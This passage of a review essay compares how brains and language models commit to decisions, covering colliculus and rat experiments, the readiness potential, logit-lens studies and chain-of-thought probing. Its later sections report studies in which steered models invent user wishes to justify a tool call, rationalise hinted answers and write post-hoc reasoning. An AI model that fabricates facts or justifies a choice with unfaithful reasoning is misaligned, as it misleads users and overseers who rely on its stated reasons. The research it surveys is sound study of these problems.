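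On 10.4% of trials, the colliculus also produced a burst while the monkey was still deciding. These bursts were smaller, and no eye movement followed. The monkey kept weighing the options, so such a burst can't be the commitment. Both kinds of burst tended to coincide with a sudden rise in LIP activity. The rises that came with an eye movement started from an already high level, and a sudden rise and a high level together predicted the end of the decision better than either did alone. The threshold therefore seems more complicated than a fixed firing rate in LIP.

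These are correlations, and the burst before the eye movement could simply be the command to move. To test whether the colliculus helps end the decision, Stine and colleagues had to interfere with it.

### Silencing the colliculus

They injected a small amount of muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the colliculus on one side of the brain. Each side controls eye movements towards the opposite side, so if the colliculus applies the threshold, the injection should make it harder to settle on one of the two targets. Suppose that this is the left target, and that its threshold rises from 1 to 1.32 while the other stays at 1. With the same drift and noise as before, the model gives these probabilities of choosing left:

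| Motion | Both thresholds at 1 | Left threshold at 1.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Right | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Left choices become rarer in every row. They should also take longer, because z has further to go. Less obviously, choices depend more on the motion. The gap between the top and bottom rows widens from 0.46 to 0.51, and average accuracy over left and right motion rises from 73% to 76%, because the decisions rest on more evidence. A drug that merely biased the monkey against looking left would not be expected to make it more sensitive to the motion.

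Stine and colleagues found all three effects. After muscimol injections, choices of the affected target took 0.18 seconds longer, but eye movements took only 0.05 seconds longer when the monkey had simply been told which target to look at. In a version of the drift-diffusion model fitted to the behaviour, the threshold for the affected choice was 31.9% higher after muscimol and 6.6% higher after control injections, mainly of salt water.

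They also recorded from LIP during half of the muscimol sessions. Activity there built up for longer and reached a higher rate before the eye movement, about 26 spikes per second compared with about 21 without the drug. The sudden rises in LIP activity were as common as before but coincided less closely with the end of the decision. If the drug had mainly damaged the weighing, LIP activity should have been weaker. Instead, the weighing continued past its normal end, which suggests that the stopping mechanism acts on signals that have left LIP.

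Besides a raised threshold, the best fit needed a constant shift in the drift, as if the evidence had become less favourable to the affected choice. LIP activity also built up slightly more slowly early in the trial. The colliculus sends signals back to the cortex, so it may also influence the weighing. Jun and colleagues had earlier silenced the colliculus and found a bias but no sign of a raised threshold. Stine and colleagues suggest that those monkeys may not have been accumulating evidence up to a threshold at all. That is possible, but the evidence for a raised threshold still comes from only two animals.

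The experiment is good evidence that the colliculus influences when a decision ends, but weaker evidence that a decision can't end without it. The injections were kept small so that the monkeys could still do the task, and their choices remained sensible. Unaffected neurons in the colliculus, or a direct path from the frontal eye fields to the brainstem, could have ended these decisions.

Stine and colleagues suspect that the colliculus works with the basal ganglia, whose output normally inhibits it. In the circuit they propose, weak LIP activity leaves this inhibition strong, so a sudden rise in input from the cortex sets off a burst that soon dies out. Strong LIP activity lowers the inhibition, and the next sudden rise produces a full burst and an eye movement. This resembles the gate of Redgrave and colleagues, except that its opening depends partly on how far the weighing in the cortex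 has progressed. The proposal would explain why some bursts fail, but nobody has tested it directly.

### Dating a commitment that has no outward sign

The monkeys moved their eyes as soon as they had decided, so deciding and moving were hard to separate. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a task that separates them. A rat holds its nose in a port for 1.5 seconds. During that time, clicks play at random times from its left and right, over a period of 0.2 to 1 second. The rat then turns to the side with more clicks for a drink of water. It may decide halfway through the clicks, but its behaviour doesn't show this.

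Luo and colleagues recorded from 12 rats, covering two or three of six brain regions in each animal. Four of the regions were in the frontal cortex and two were in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia. They then trained an artificial neural network to find a few numbers that could account for the activity of all the neurons recorded together, along with a rule for how these numbers change. Two numbers were enough, and because there were gaps between the clicks, the researchers could split the rule into the change that a click causes and the change that happens without one.

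Early in a trial, the clicks caused most of the change in neural activity. Later they had little effect, and the activity moved mostly under its own dynamics, in a different direction. The state of the whole population can be pictured as a single point on a map with one axis for each neuron. In the first phase, clicks push the point east or west. In the second, the point moves almost at right angles to this, north for one choice and south for the other. Neurons that respond strongly while the rat is weighing the clicks may therefore carry little information about the choice once it is settled, and others may start to respond only then.

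The researchers suspected that the turn was the moment of commitment. They built a simpler model to time it on single trials. In this model, z follows the drift-diffusion equation, but each neuron's activity depends on z differently before and after z reaches a threshold. They used the clicks, the neural activity and the rat's choice to calculate the probability that z had already reached a threshold, and took the moment this probability passed 0.8 as the time of commitment. They could do this on about 35% of trials. The time of commitment varied widely relative to both the first click and the rat's movement, which sometimes came more than a second after the commitment.

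If the rat commits at this moment, later clicks should not affect its choice. Luo and colleagues tested this on 9,397 trials in which clicks played for at least 0.2 seconds both before and after the inferred commitment time. They lined the trials up by that time and estimated how much an extra click on one side at each moment shifted the rat's choice. Clicks influenced the choice until the inferred commitment, when their influence immediately fell to about zero. When the researchers lined up the trials by the first click instead, the influence changed smoothly over time, as it would if the rats committed at a different time on each trial.

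This is the most direct evidence so far of a hidden moment of commitment, but the test is not fully independent, because the model that dated the commitment already assumed that later clicks have no effect and used the clicks and the choice as well as the neural activity. If late clicks pointed strongly to the left and the rat still went right, the model would for that reason alone treat an early commitment to the right as more probable. Some of the drop in the clicks' effect could come from this. Reassuringly, the first analysis, which assumed no threshold and did not use the rats' choices, also found a change from a phase driven by the clicks to one that was not.

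In the other 65% of trials, the rat may not have committed before the clicks ended, or the method may have missed the moment when it did. The rats were less accurate on these trials, and the evidence tended to be weaker, as expected if z often did not reach a threshold.

Some of the variation in when animals commit may begin before any evidence arrives. In *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics* (Boucher, Wang and colleagues, 2023), two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard was mostly red or mostly green. The difficulty of the checkerboard explained only about 12% of the variation in one monkey's response times and 1.5% in the other's. Activity in the premotor cortex before the checkerboard appeared predicted how quickly the monkey would respond, but not which colour it would choose. In the drift-diffusion model, a head start for z would favour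 one option, so these results look more like a change in threshold or urgency, which alters the timing for both options.

### One moment in many regions

Luo and colleagues found the transition in all six regions, but to different degrees. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex were more involved in the weighing, while those in the frontal orienting fields, which help control turning, were involved about equally before and after commitment. Because each rat provided data from only two or three regions, the study could not show whether the change happens at the same time across the brain.

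Bondy, Charlton and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Brain-wide coordination of internal signals during decision-making*, also with rats. They read the time of commitment from the primary motor cortex alone. At that time, both the activity that predicted the choice and the correlations between regions changed in a coordinated way across the brain. Before then, separate estimates of the coming choice from each region's activity had risen and fallen together, and a single variable accounted for most of this shared movement. The regions seem to have been taking part in one decision rather than making several in parallel. This is close to Cisek's distributed consensus, but adds that the consensus can arrive abruptly.

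Commitment can therefore happen abruptly even when it involves many brain regions. These rats probably had a decision point, in the sense of a moment, on at least some trials. The recordings do not identify a place where the decision was made, because a change in many regions at once could still have a local trigger. Luo and colleagues suggest that a signal from the midbrain might trigger the change, as other researchers have found for the switch from planning a movement to making it in mice. Luo's team did not record from the midbrain, so this remains a guess.

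The weighing may also be more widely distributed across the brain than the stopping, which may have a specific site, at least for choices that end in an eye movement. In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) found that evidence built up in parallel across most brain areas in mice that had learned to report changes in a moving image. But the muscimol experiment shows that interfering with one small structure can change how much evidence an animal requires.

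The brain could represent stopping in a separate place and still make a single decision. To distinguish when monkeys decide from what they decide, So, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, trained two monkeys to look at a neutral blue target as soon as they had judged the direction of the dots, and later at a red target to report that direction. A single drift-diffusion process explained both reports well, and a model in which the monkeys stopped at a deadline unrelated to the evidence did much worse. Yet largely different neurons in LIP predicted the two reports. Fluctuations in the activity that predicted the direction tended to precede similar fluctuations in the activity that predicted the moment of stopping. Since LIP neurons favour particular target locations, the separation may reflect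 the use of two targets more than a general division between "when" and "what".

So and colleagues also point out that people sometimes reverse a choice after they have started to move, when evidence still on its way through the brain arrives in time to change it. People can therefore keep weighing their options after committing to begin an action, and the sharp cut-off in the rats may not hold for every task.

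All of these animals had practised one kind of choice many times, with two options, a steady supply of evidence and about a second to decide. Stine and colleagues doubt that the colliculus ends every kind of decision. They think it more likely that each decision ends in the circuits for the action it leads to, such as those for reaching when the choice is what to pick up. There are signs that weighing evidence up to a threshold is not limited to choices like these. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* reports that electrical activity in people making voluntary choices also built up noisily to a fixed level. This finding bears on the readiness potential, the slow rise in brain activity before a voluntary movement. But no experiment has yet followed neurons through a decision such as whether to move to another city, where someone may gather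 evidence for months, decide and then reconsider.

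## At which layer does a language model settle on its answer?

The rats that Luo and colleagues studied weighed clicks for up to a second, so researchers could look for when during that time the rats committed to a choice. A language model produces a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question in one forward pass. But its layers run in a fixed order, so researchers can look for the layer after which the answer stops changing.

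### Reading an answer from a middle layer

The usual tool for this is the logit lens. A transformer normally converts its residual stream into scores for tokens only after the last layer. The logit lens does the same conversion earlier:

1. Run the model on a question that ends where the answer should begin, and record the residual stream at the last token position after every layer.

2. Take the vector from one layer, such as layer 20 of 36, and rescale it with the normalisation step that the model applies before its output.

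3. Multiply the result by the model's own output matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

4. Compare the scores for "A", "B", "C" and "D". The letter with the highest score leads at that layer.

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the lens shows a running total. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the lens as setting the later layers' contributions to zero. Suppose the five contributions in the earlier toy example arrive in the order −0.4, −0.3, +0.6, +0.7 and +0.9. A's lead over B is then −0.4, −0.7, −0.1, 0.6 and finally 1.5, so A goes ahead at the fourth step. Without that step, A would still win by 0.8. In the original order, which began with +0.9, A leads from the start. An answer therefore does not necessarily depend on the layer at which it takes the lead.

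The lens can also give a wrong picture of a layer. The output matrix is meant for the final layer's vectors, but earlier layers may hold the same information in a different form. Belrose and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens, and its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of a small and a much larger model from another family, Pythia, differed by 0.0068 bits. In more than half of the layers of two other models, the lens's top token was often just the input token.

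Belrose and colleagues therefore built the tuned lens, which first applies a correction to each layer's vector. They trained the corrections to bring each layer's reading as close as possible to the model's final output. In one example from GPT-Neo, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21, but the tuned lens did. However, the tuned lens is a kind of probe, so it may pick up information that predicts the answer before the model has turned that information into an answer. The two lenses can therefore show the same answer appearing at different layers. With either lens, the token that ranks first at an early layer can differ from the final answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

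### A hard decision layer?

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used the logit lens to look for what they call the hard decision layer. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Granite and Mistral families, on 100 four-option questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. For each question, they took the option that the model ranked first at the end and found its rank at every layer. They then averaged each layer's ranks across the questions. The hard decision layer is the one where this average improves most from the previous layer.

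In Qwen, this was layer 25 of 36 for all four sets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, accuracy through the lens jumped at layer 25 from 0.26, about the level of guessing, to 0.87, close to the final output's 0.86. In Llama, accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.63 at layer 18 of 32 and reached 0.80 only at the end. The layer stayed the same when questions had three or five options. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that models commit to an answer at this layer, and that the layer is a natural property of their architecture.

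The rule always returns some layer, because even a gradual rise has a steepest step, so we also need to know how much of the change happens in that step. The ranks are a better guide to this than the accuracies, because the paper describes the accuracies in one place as values for single layers and in another as averages over all the layers before or after the jump. The eventual answer finishes at rank 1 by definition, so we can calculate how much of the remaining distance to rank 1 it covers in one layer.

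| Model | Question set | Layer | Average rank just before | Average rank at the layer | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | CommonsenseQA | 25 | 2.42 | 1.01 | 99% |
| Llama | CommonsenseQA | 18 | 2.54 | 1.52 | 66% |
| Mistral | CommonsenseQA | 20 | 1.97 | 1.36 | 63% |
| Granite | CommonsenseQA | 32 | 2.45 | 1.73 | 50% |
| Qwen | SuperGPQA | 25 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 96% |
| Llama | SuperGPQA | 23 | 2.11 | 1.58 | 48% |
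| Mistral | SuperGPQA | 20 | 2.08 | 1.50 | 54% |
| Granite | SuperGPQA | 33 | 2.12 | 1.74 | 34% |

Qwen fits the claim well. At layer 25, its eventual answer already led on 99 of the 100 CommonsenseQA questions. Llama's eventual answer had an average rank of 1.52 at layer 18, which means that Llama had not yet settled on it for at least 18 of the 100 questions, because another option was still ahead. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that engineers could remove the layers after the hard decision layer with little loss, but by their own figures, this would lower Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by about 17 percentage points.

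The layer given by the rule also changed with the question set. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the rule gave layer 23 for Llama instead of 18, and layer 33 for Granite instead of 32. Llama's final accuracy on SuperGPQA was only 0.32, so with 100 questions the shift may be noise. After Llama had extra training on similar questions, the rule gave layer 18 again.

Averaging over questions can also hide what happens on individual ones. If the model settled on each answer abruptly, but at a different layer for each question, the average would change smoothly, just as the influence of the clicks did when Luo and colleagues lined up their trials by the first click. Options that keep swapping places on individual questions can also cancel out, making the average look steadier than the single cases. In Qwen, however, neither effect can explain much. The average rank on CommonsenseQA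 was close to the 2.5 expected from a random order just before layer 25 and almost 1 at layer 25, so the ranking must have switched at that layer for most questions.

A shared switch could still have more to do with the answer format than with choosing an answer. On the same questions from the QASC question set, Qwen's accuracy through the lens rose from 0.70 at layer 25 to 0.72 at the end when the labels were letters, and from 0.57 to 0.77 when they were Roman numerals. Only the labels differed, but with Roman numerals much more of the improvement came after layer 25, where the model had supposedly decided.

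### Choosing an option and choosing its letter

To answer "B", a model has to work out which option is right and which letter labels it. A lens that scores only letters can't detect the first step until the model has done the second. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that a middle layer might favour "b" or "second" instead of "B".

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated choosing an option from producing its letter in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes to read the correct answer from the positions after the list of options. In the middle layers, the probes could do this at the line break after the last option, before the prompt asked for an answer. When the researchers reassigned the letters but kept the options in the same order, these probes still identified the correct option's place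 in the list, but no longer its letter. Late-layer probes at the positions just before the answer identified the letter rather than the place in the list.

This suggests that the models first select an option and later attach a letter to it. But Wong and colleagues found that replacing the part of the state that the early probes read had almost no effect on the answer, while the same replacement at the last position before the answer had a strong effect. So the early signal encodes the correct option, but the experiment does not show that the models use it in this form. In addition, the probes learned to predict the correct answer, which may differ from the model's choice.

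Activation patching gives stronger evidence that the lens can show an answer later than the model settles on it. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) ran Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, on pairs of prompts that asked the same question but listed the right option in different places. They copied the state at the last position from one run into the other. Copying it from layer 24 decisively switched the answer letter, but copying it from earlier layers did not change the top answer. In the lens, the letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. So the information that determined the answer was present at least two layers before the lens showed it clearly.

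When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the lens first showed some probability for A, B, C and D, even though none of these were in the prompt. The probability of the correct label rose abruptly at layer 29, and patching before that layer also failed to produce the new label. Based on a related test with digits, they suggest that layer 24 may encode the option's position in the list and layer 29 the symbol at that position. If so, Olmo selects the option at layer 24 and the token at layer 29.

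### Choosing between two documents

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, studied a choice between documents rather than letters. They gave a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters and 24 layers a question and two documents that supported incompatible answers. For instance, one document put Irish independence in 1922 and the other in 1985. The model often answered from one document without mentioning the conflict.

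To find this choice inside the model, Assefa and Cho took the average state when the model answered from the second document and subtracted the average state when it answered from the first. The resulting direction worked best in layer 13, at the tokens around the answer. When one answer from each document is picked at random, the answer from the second document scores higher on this direction about 99% of the time. The direction also tracked the chosen document when the researchers swapped the order of the two. However, readings from the end of the prompt and the start of the response were much weaker, so the best reading may partly reflect an answer the model had already begun to write.

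Steering shows that the direction affects the answer as well as recording it. Without steering, the model followed the second document in 51.5% of 200 test cases. Pushing the model's state towards that document raised the share to 74.7%, and pushing it the other way lowered the share to 32.2%. Pushing it in random directions left the share between 51% and 52.3%. But the push towards the second document switched only 41 of the 97 answers that had come from the first.

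Steering had a much weaker effect in Google's Gemma 3 1B. A direction at layer 12 tracked the chosen document almost as well as in Qwen, but steering along it switched the document in only 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction. All but one of the 28 switches went the expected way, so the effect is probably real. The comparison with Qwen is not quite fair, because Assefa and Cho steered both the end of the prompt and the response in Qwen, but only the response in Gemma.

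They also traced the signal in Qwen to about 156 neurons in the MLPs, mostly in layers 11 to 14. They chose neurons whose activity around the answer predicted which document the model followed, then measured how far these neurons' combined outputs moved the state along the direction. This movement separated the two kinds of answer with a score of 0.934, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random sets of neurons from the same layers averaged 0.536, though two sets in a hundred did as well as the chosen one. An earlier attempt to change the model's behaviour by subtracting or scaling this sparse signal had little effect. The neurons contribute to the signal, but there is no evidence that the model's choice depends on them.

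Assefa and Cho also used 30 questions to compare three measures of when the preference for one document begins. The first tokens of the two answers began to separate at a median of layer 4.5 when read through a logit lens. The signal from the selected neurons began at layer 11, and a signal based only on attention began at layer 15. The sample is small, and the lens is least reliable in early layers, so the layer 4.5 figure is somewhat doubtful. But the three results span more than ten of the model's 24 layers, so the start of a choice can depend heavily on how one measures it.

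Other measures can also give different layers. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) examined how a larger Qwen model represents emotions. Steering worked best at layer 19, a probe's accuracy levelled off at layer 20, and the word for the emotion entered the lens's top 50 tokens at layer 23.

A model that has chosen one document can still tell the user that the documents disagree. Assefa and Cho instructed the Qwen model to do this, but it mentioned the conflict in only 35.3% of 1,500 responses. The internal signal that best predicted whether it would mention the conflict was at layer 17, four layers above the signal for the choice of document, and was less accurate than that signal. Steering at layer 17 made the model mention the conflict in up to 29 of 109 cases where it had not followed the instruction. Adding a second direction, which discouraged a one-sided answer, raised the number to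 46.

Disclosure and the choice of document therefore seem to be separate states. The signal for disclosure was clearest at layer 17, at the last position before the response, while the signal for the chosen document was clearest at layer 13, around the answer itself. The model finishes all 24 layers at one position before it writes the next token, so it passed layer 17 at the earlier position before it reached layer 13 at the later one. Disclosure's higher layer thus doesn't mean that the model settles it later.

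### How the possibilities narrow

All these methods look for a particular token or direction. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) instead measured the intrinsic dimension of a model's states at each layer. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points. Points along a coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of one, although the wire sits in three-dimensional space.

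One way to estimate it is to compare each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are evenly scattered in d dimensions, the probability that the second distance is more than r times the first is

P(ratio > r) = r^(−d)

The median ratio is therefore 2^(1/d). On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, but in ten dimensions it is only about 7% further.

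Joshi and colleagues applied this and two similar methods to 28 models, using the states at the last position across many multiple-choice questions. The dimension of the MLP outputs usually rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. The dimension was often between 5 and 37, although the vectors contained 768 to 4,096 numbers. For most models, accuracy through the logit lens began to rise sharply around the peak or soon after it. The models may first compute many features of a question and then keep mainly those that matter for the answer.

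Joshi and colleagues describe this link as a correlation. The dimension may fall simply because every question in these tests leads to one of a few letters, so the states become more alike as they approach the output. Intrinsic dimension also describes a whole set of questions, so we can't use it to determine when the model settled on an answer to any one of them. In arithmetic problems without listed options, the changes were more gradual.

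Answers to multiple-choice questions are also an unusual kind of text. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, studied six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters as they continued nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films. For each token, Hu found the earliest layer after which the lens's top choice never changed. Depending on the model, 33% to 85% of tokens settled in the top quarter of the layers, and the share was above half in five of the six models. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the median token settled 87% of the way up.

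This definition is much stricter than the steepest-change rule. A token that takes the lead at layer 10 but briefly loses it near the top counts as settling late, even if nearly all of its rise came at layer 10. Most tokens settled earlier in only one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. That model is a poor guide to normal text because it fell into a loop, using only 45 different tokens in a run of 2,048.

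Hu also found that the lens's probabilities became concentrated on fewer tokens in the middle layers, before the top token settled. This suggests that a model may narrow the possibilities gradually, well before it settles on one. However, the finding describes the lens's readings and does not show which layers the choice depends on.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used ablation to test whether the answer signals that the lens detects affect the output. The experimenters removed the answer token's direction from the model's state at four depths. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this changed whether the answer to a maths problem was correct in up to 23% of cases. In a 32-billion-parameter model, tested on a different set of problems, the figure reached 55%, and the effect was largest in the late layers. The paper does not conclude that models always settle late. The effect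 may peak in the late layers only because ablation near the output, like steering there, acts directly on the token's score.

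## Does an early signal that predicts a choice show that the choice has been made?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought before it answers. Researchers can often predict its choice from its internal activity before it writes any of this text. An early prediction does not by itself show that the model has already decided, or that the reasoning comes too late to matter. Neuroscientists have long argued over a similar inference from a brain signal that appears before people say they have decided to move.

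### Libet's experiment

In 1983, the physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published an experiment in which people made a simple movement whenever they felt the urge. They watched a rotating clock and reported its position at the moment they first felt it. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG).

In experiments of this kind, people usually report feeling the urge to move about 0.2 seconds before the movement. But averaged recordings of brain activity show a slow drift in voltage, called the readiness potential, that can begin about two seconds before the movement. On the best-known interpretation, the brain decides to move when the readiness potential starts, and the person becomes aware of this decision only later.

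Cheron and Cebolla (2026) point out in *The performance of mind* that the participants had already decided to move when the readiness potential began, because they had agreed to do the task. Only the timing was still open, so the readiness potential could show at most that the brain had settled the timing early.

Even this is doubtful. In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the movement starts when a randomly fluctuating signal happens to cross a threshold. Their model resembles the drift-diffusion model, with a leak added:

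dx = (I − kx) dt + c dW

Here a constant push towards the threshold, I, replaces the drift, and the leak, kx, grows with the signal x. The noise works as before. With the published values of I = 0.11 and k = 0.5, the signal would level off at I/k = 0.22 without noise. The threshold is 0.298, so the signal crosses it only through a chance fluctuation.

This model can produce a slow build-up in the average without one in the single trials. Suppose that x has levelled off and is fluctuating around 0.22. Because of the leak, its values s seconds apart have a correlation of e^(−0.5s). If we select only the moments when x is at the threshold, 0.078 above its usual level, then on average it was 61% of that distance above its usual level one second earlier, 37% two seconds earlier, and 14% four seconds earlier. (The full model gives somewhat lower figures, because the signal can't have crossed the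 threshold before.) These averages form a smooth curve that rises towards the movement, like the readiness potential. The curve appears because we selected the moments when a fluctuating signal ended high, so the start of the curve doesn't mark any event.

If this is right, the brain settles the timing only when the signal crosses the threshold, shortly before the movement.

### Is the readiness potential only noise?

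In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) argue that many summaries of this model overstate the role of noise. They simulated 10,000 trials and added up each input's contribution by the time the signal crossed the threshold. Before leakage, the constant push had contributed 0.7 on average and the noise about zero. The noise explains why one movement comes sooner than another, but without the push, the model's waiting times do not match those of real participants.

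They also point out that nobody has measured the supposed fluctuations on single trials, and that a model without them produces a similar readiness potential. In that model, the signal starts each trial at a random level and rises in a straight line at a random speed, so the time of the movement is fixed from the start. The same average curve is therefore compatible with either an early or a late decision, and Bogler and colleagues consider the dispute unsettled.

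Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, tried to answer this question by interrupting people. Their 24 participants waited about three seconds on each trial and then pressed a key whenever they liked. On some trials, a tone sounded at a random moment before they pressed, and they had to hold still and say whether they had already been preparing to press. The researchers aligned these trials to the tone rather than the movement, so they were not selecting moments when a movement was about to occur.

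In the 20 participants with a visible readiness potential, the voltage just before the tone was about the same whether or not they said they had been preparing. The data were about 11 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one. A clear build-up came before the tone when participants pressed the key within 0.2 seconds of it, apparently because they could no longer stop. When Gavenas and colleagues counted these trials as "preparing", the "preparing" trials also showed a build-up. This may be why some earlier studies linked the readiness potential to awareness of preparing.

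Gavenas and colleagues then simulated several models. A model in which a hidden decision sets off a steady rise wrongly predicted a difference between the two answers, and so did the straight-line model. The fluctuating-signal model matched the recordings, but only if people based their answers on whether the signal was rising or falling just after the tone. If they used something unrelated to the readiness potential, every model fits. The study is therefore good evidence that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing, but weaker evidence that fluctuations cause it.

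The early part of the readiness potential also predicts single movements poorly. Gavenas and colleagues cite a study that used EEG to predict movements as they were about to happen. Its predictions were 78% accurate and came only about 0.62 seconds before the movement on average, although the averaged readiness potential starts more than 1.5 seconds before.

### Reading a tool choice before the reasoning starts

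Early signals in language models predict single choices much better. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines the same choice that Gong and colleagues studied, whether a model calls a tool, but in models that reason first. The experiments used two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of requests. In When2Call, a tool call is the right response to about 57% of the requests. BFCL mixes simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that don't match any available tool.

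The researchers trained probes at nine token positions, from the last one before the reasoning to the first one after it. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one (0.5 is chance). Before the first reasoning token, the best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The scores dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were close to 1 by the end.

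The reading taken before the model reasoned agreed with the reading taken at the end in over 80% of cases, and the final reading almost perfectly matched what the model did. Two unrelated readings that each favoured a call 57% of the time would agree in 51% of cases. So the early reading predicts the final one better than chance, but the two differed in up to a fifth of cases.

A probe reads one token position, but the model can still use what it stored at earlier positions, so the dip may not mean that the model became less sure. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found a much larger dip when they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. In one set of questions, a probe at layer 20 identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% at the end. The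 hint was in the prompt the whole time, so the model never lost access to it.

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether the early signal influences the choice by steering the models. They steered with the average difference between a model's states before reasoning in cases where it went on to call a tool and cases where it did not. They used 100 test cases in each direction. The table shows how often the strongest steering they tried changed the choice.

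| Model | Requests | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated task, which separated true statements from false ones, did not change any choices. This is strong evidence that the tool-call direction in particular influences the choice. It is weaker evidence that the state before the reasoning influences it, because the researchers applied the vector during the reasoning and the answer as well as the prompt.

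Steering Qwen3-4B also worked less well when the model did not reason. On When2Call, steering prevented 18% of calls without reasoning, compared with 49% with it, and added calls in 29% of cases, compared with 62%. If the model had finished deciding before it began to reason, we would not expect reasoning to make this much difference. Perhaps each steered sentence made the next one more likely to favor the same choice.

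The reasoning often justified the new choice. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B originally explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models acted as judges and compared the steered responses with the original ones. On When2Call, they agreed on the label for 58 of the 62 responses in which steering had added a tool call to Qwen's output. In 53 of these, Qwen mainly invented facts, settings or wishes of the user, and in the other five it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. The model invented things less often when steering prevented a call. In 18 of the 27 such cases on which the judges agreed, the main change was that the model hesitated more.

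Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation, in which the model chooses first and then writes text to justify the choice. But steering affected the text as well as the choice, so the text could also have influenced the choice. Steering towards a tool call may have led the model to write something false about what the user wanted, and that false statement may then have made the call more likely.

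### Can the reasoning still change the answer?

An early signal that predicts a choice could reflect a decision that the reasoning can no longer change. It could also reflect a leaning that the reasoning may confirm or overturn, as when a doctor suspects flu before ordering a test. Or it could reflect a feature of the question that makes one answer likely, such as the lack of a suitable tool, which the model has encoded without yet favouring a response. We can't tell these apart by steering, because altering any of them could change the outcome.

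One way to tell a finished decision from a leaning is to change the model's reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. These models can write a chain of thought but, unlike reasoning models, aren't specially trained to do so. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from a short description, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

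Probes predicted each model's answer just before its reasoning began. Separately, for each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. They either replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis or edited it to support the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Answers changed without reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
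|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The most revealing results come from the anachronism questions, where the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly and the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach it. Yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. By the definition of commitment used for the rats, these models were not committed, because further input could still change their choice. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning open to revision. One weakness of the test is that the models did not write the misleading text themselves. If they rarely produce such text on their own, the early answer would usually survive.

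The logical deduction questions show that a poor probe score doesn't mean the model hasn't found an answer. Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its answers without the reasoning, although its probe scored only 0.69. The answer may have been present in a form that this simple probe couldn't detect, or the model may have worked it out after the ellipsis.

Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction, which always changed more answers than steering in random directions of the same length. But at high strengths, the random directions also changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing. In a sample of 200 changed answers, another language model judged that 54% had reasoning with both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow from the premises, which suggests that the reasoning had often broken down.

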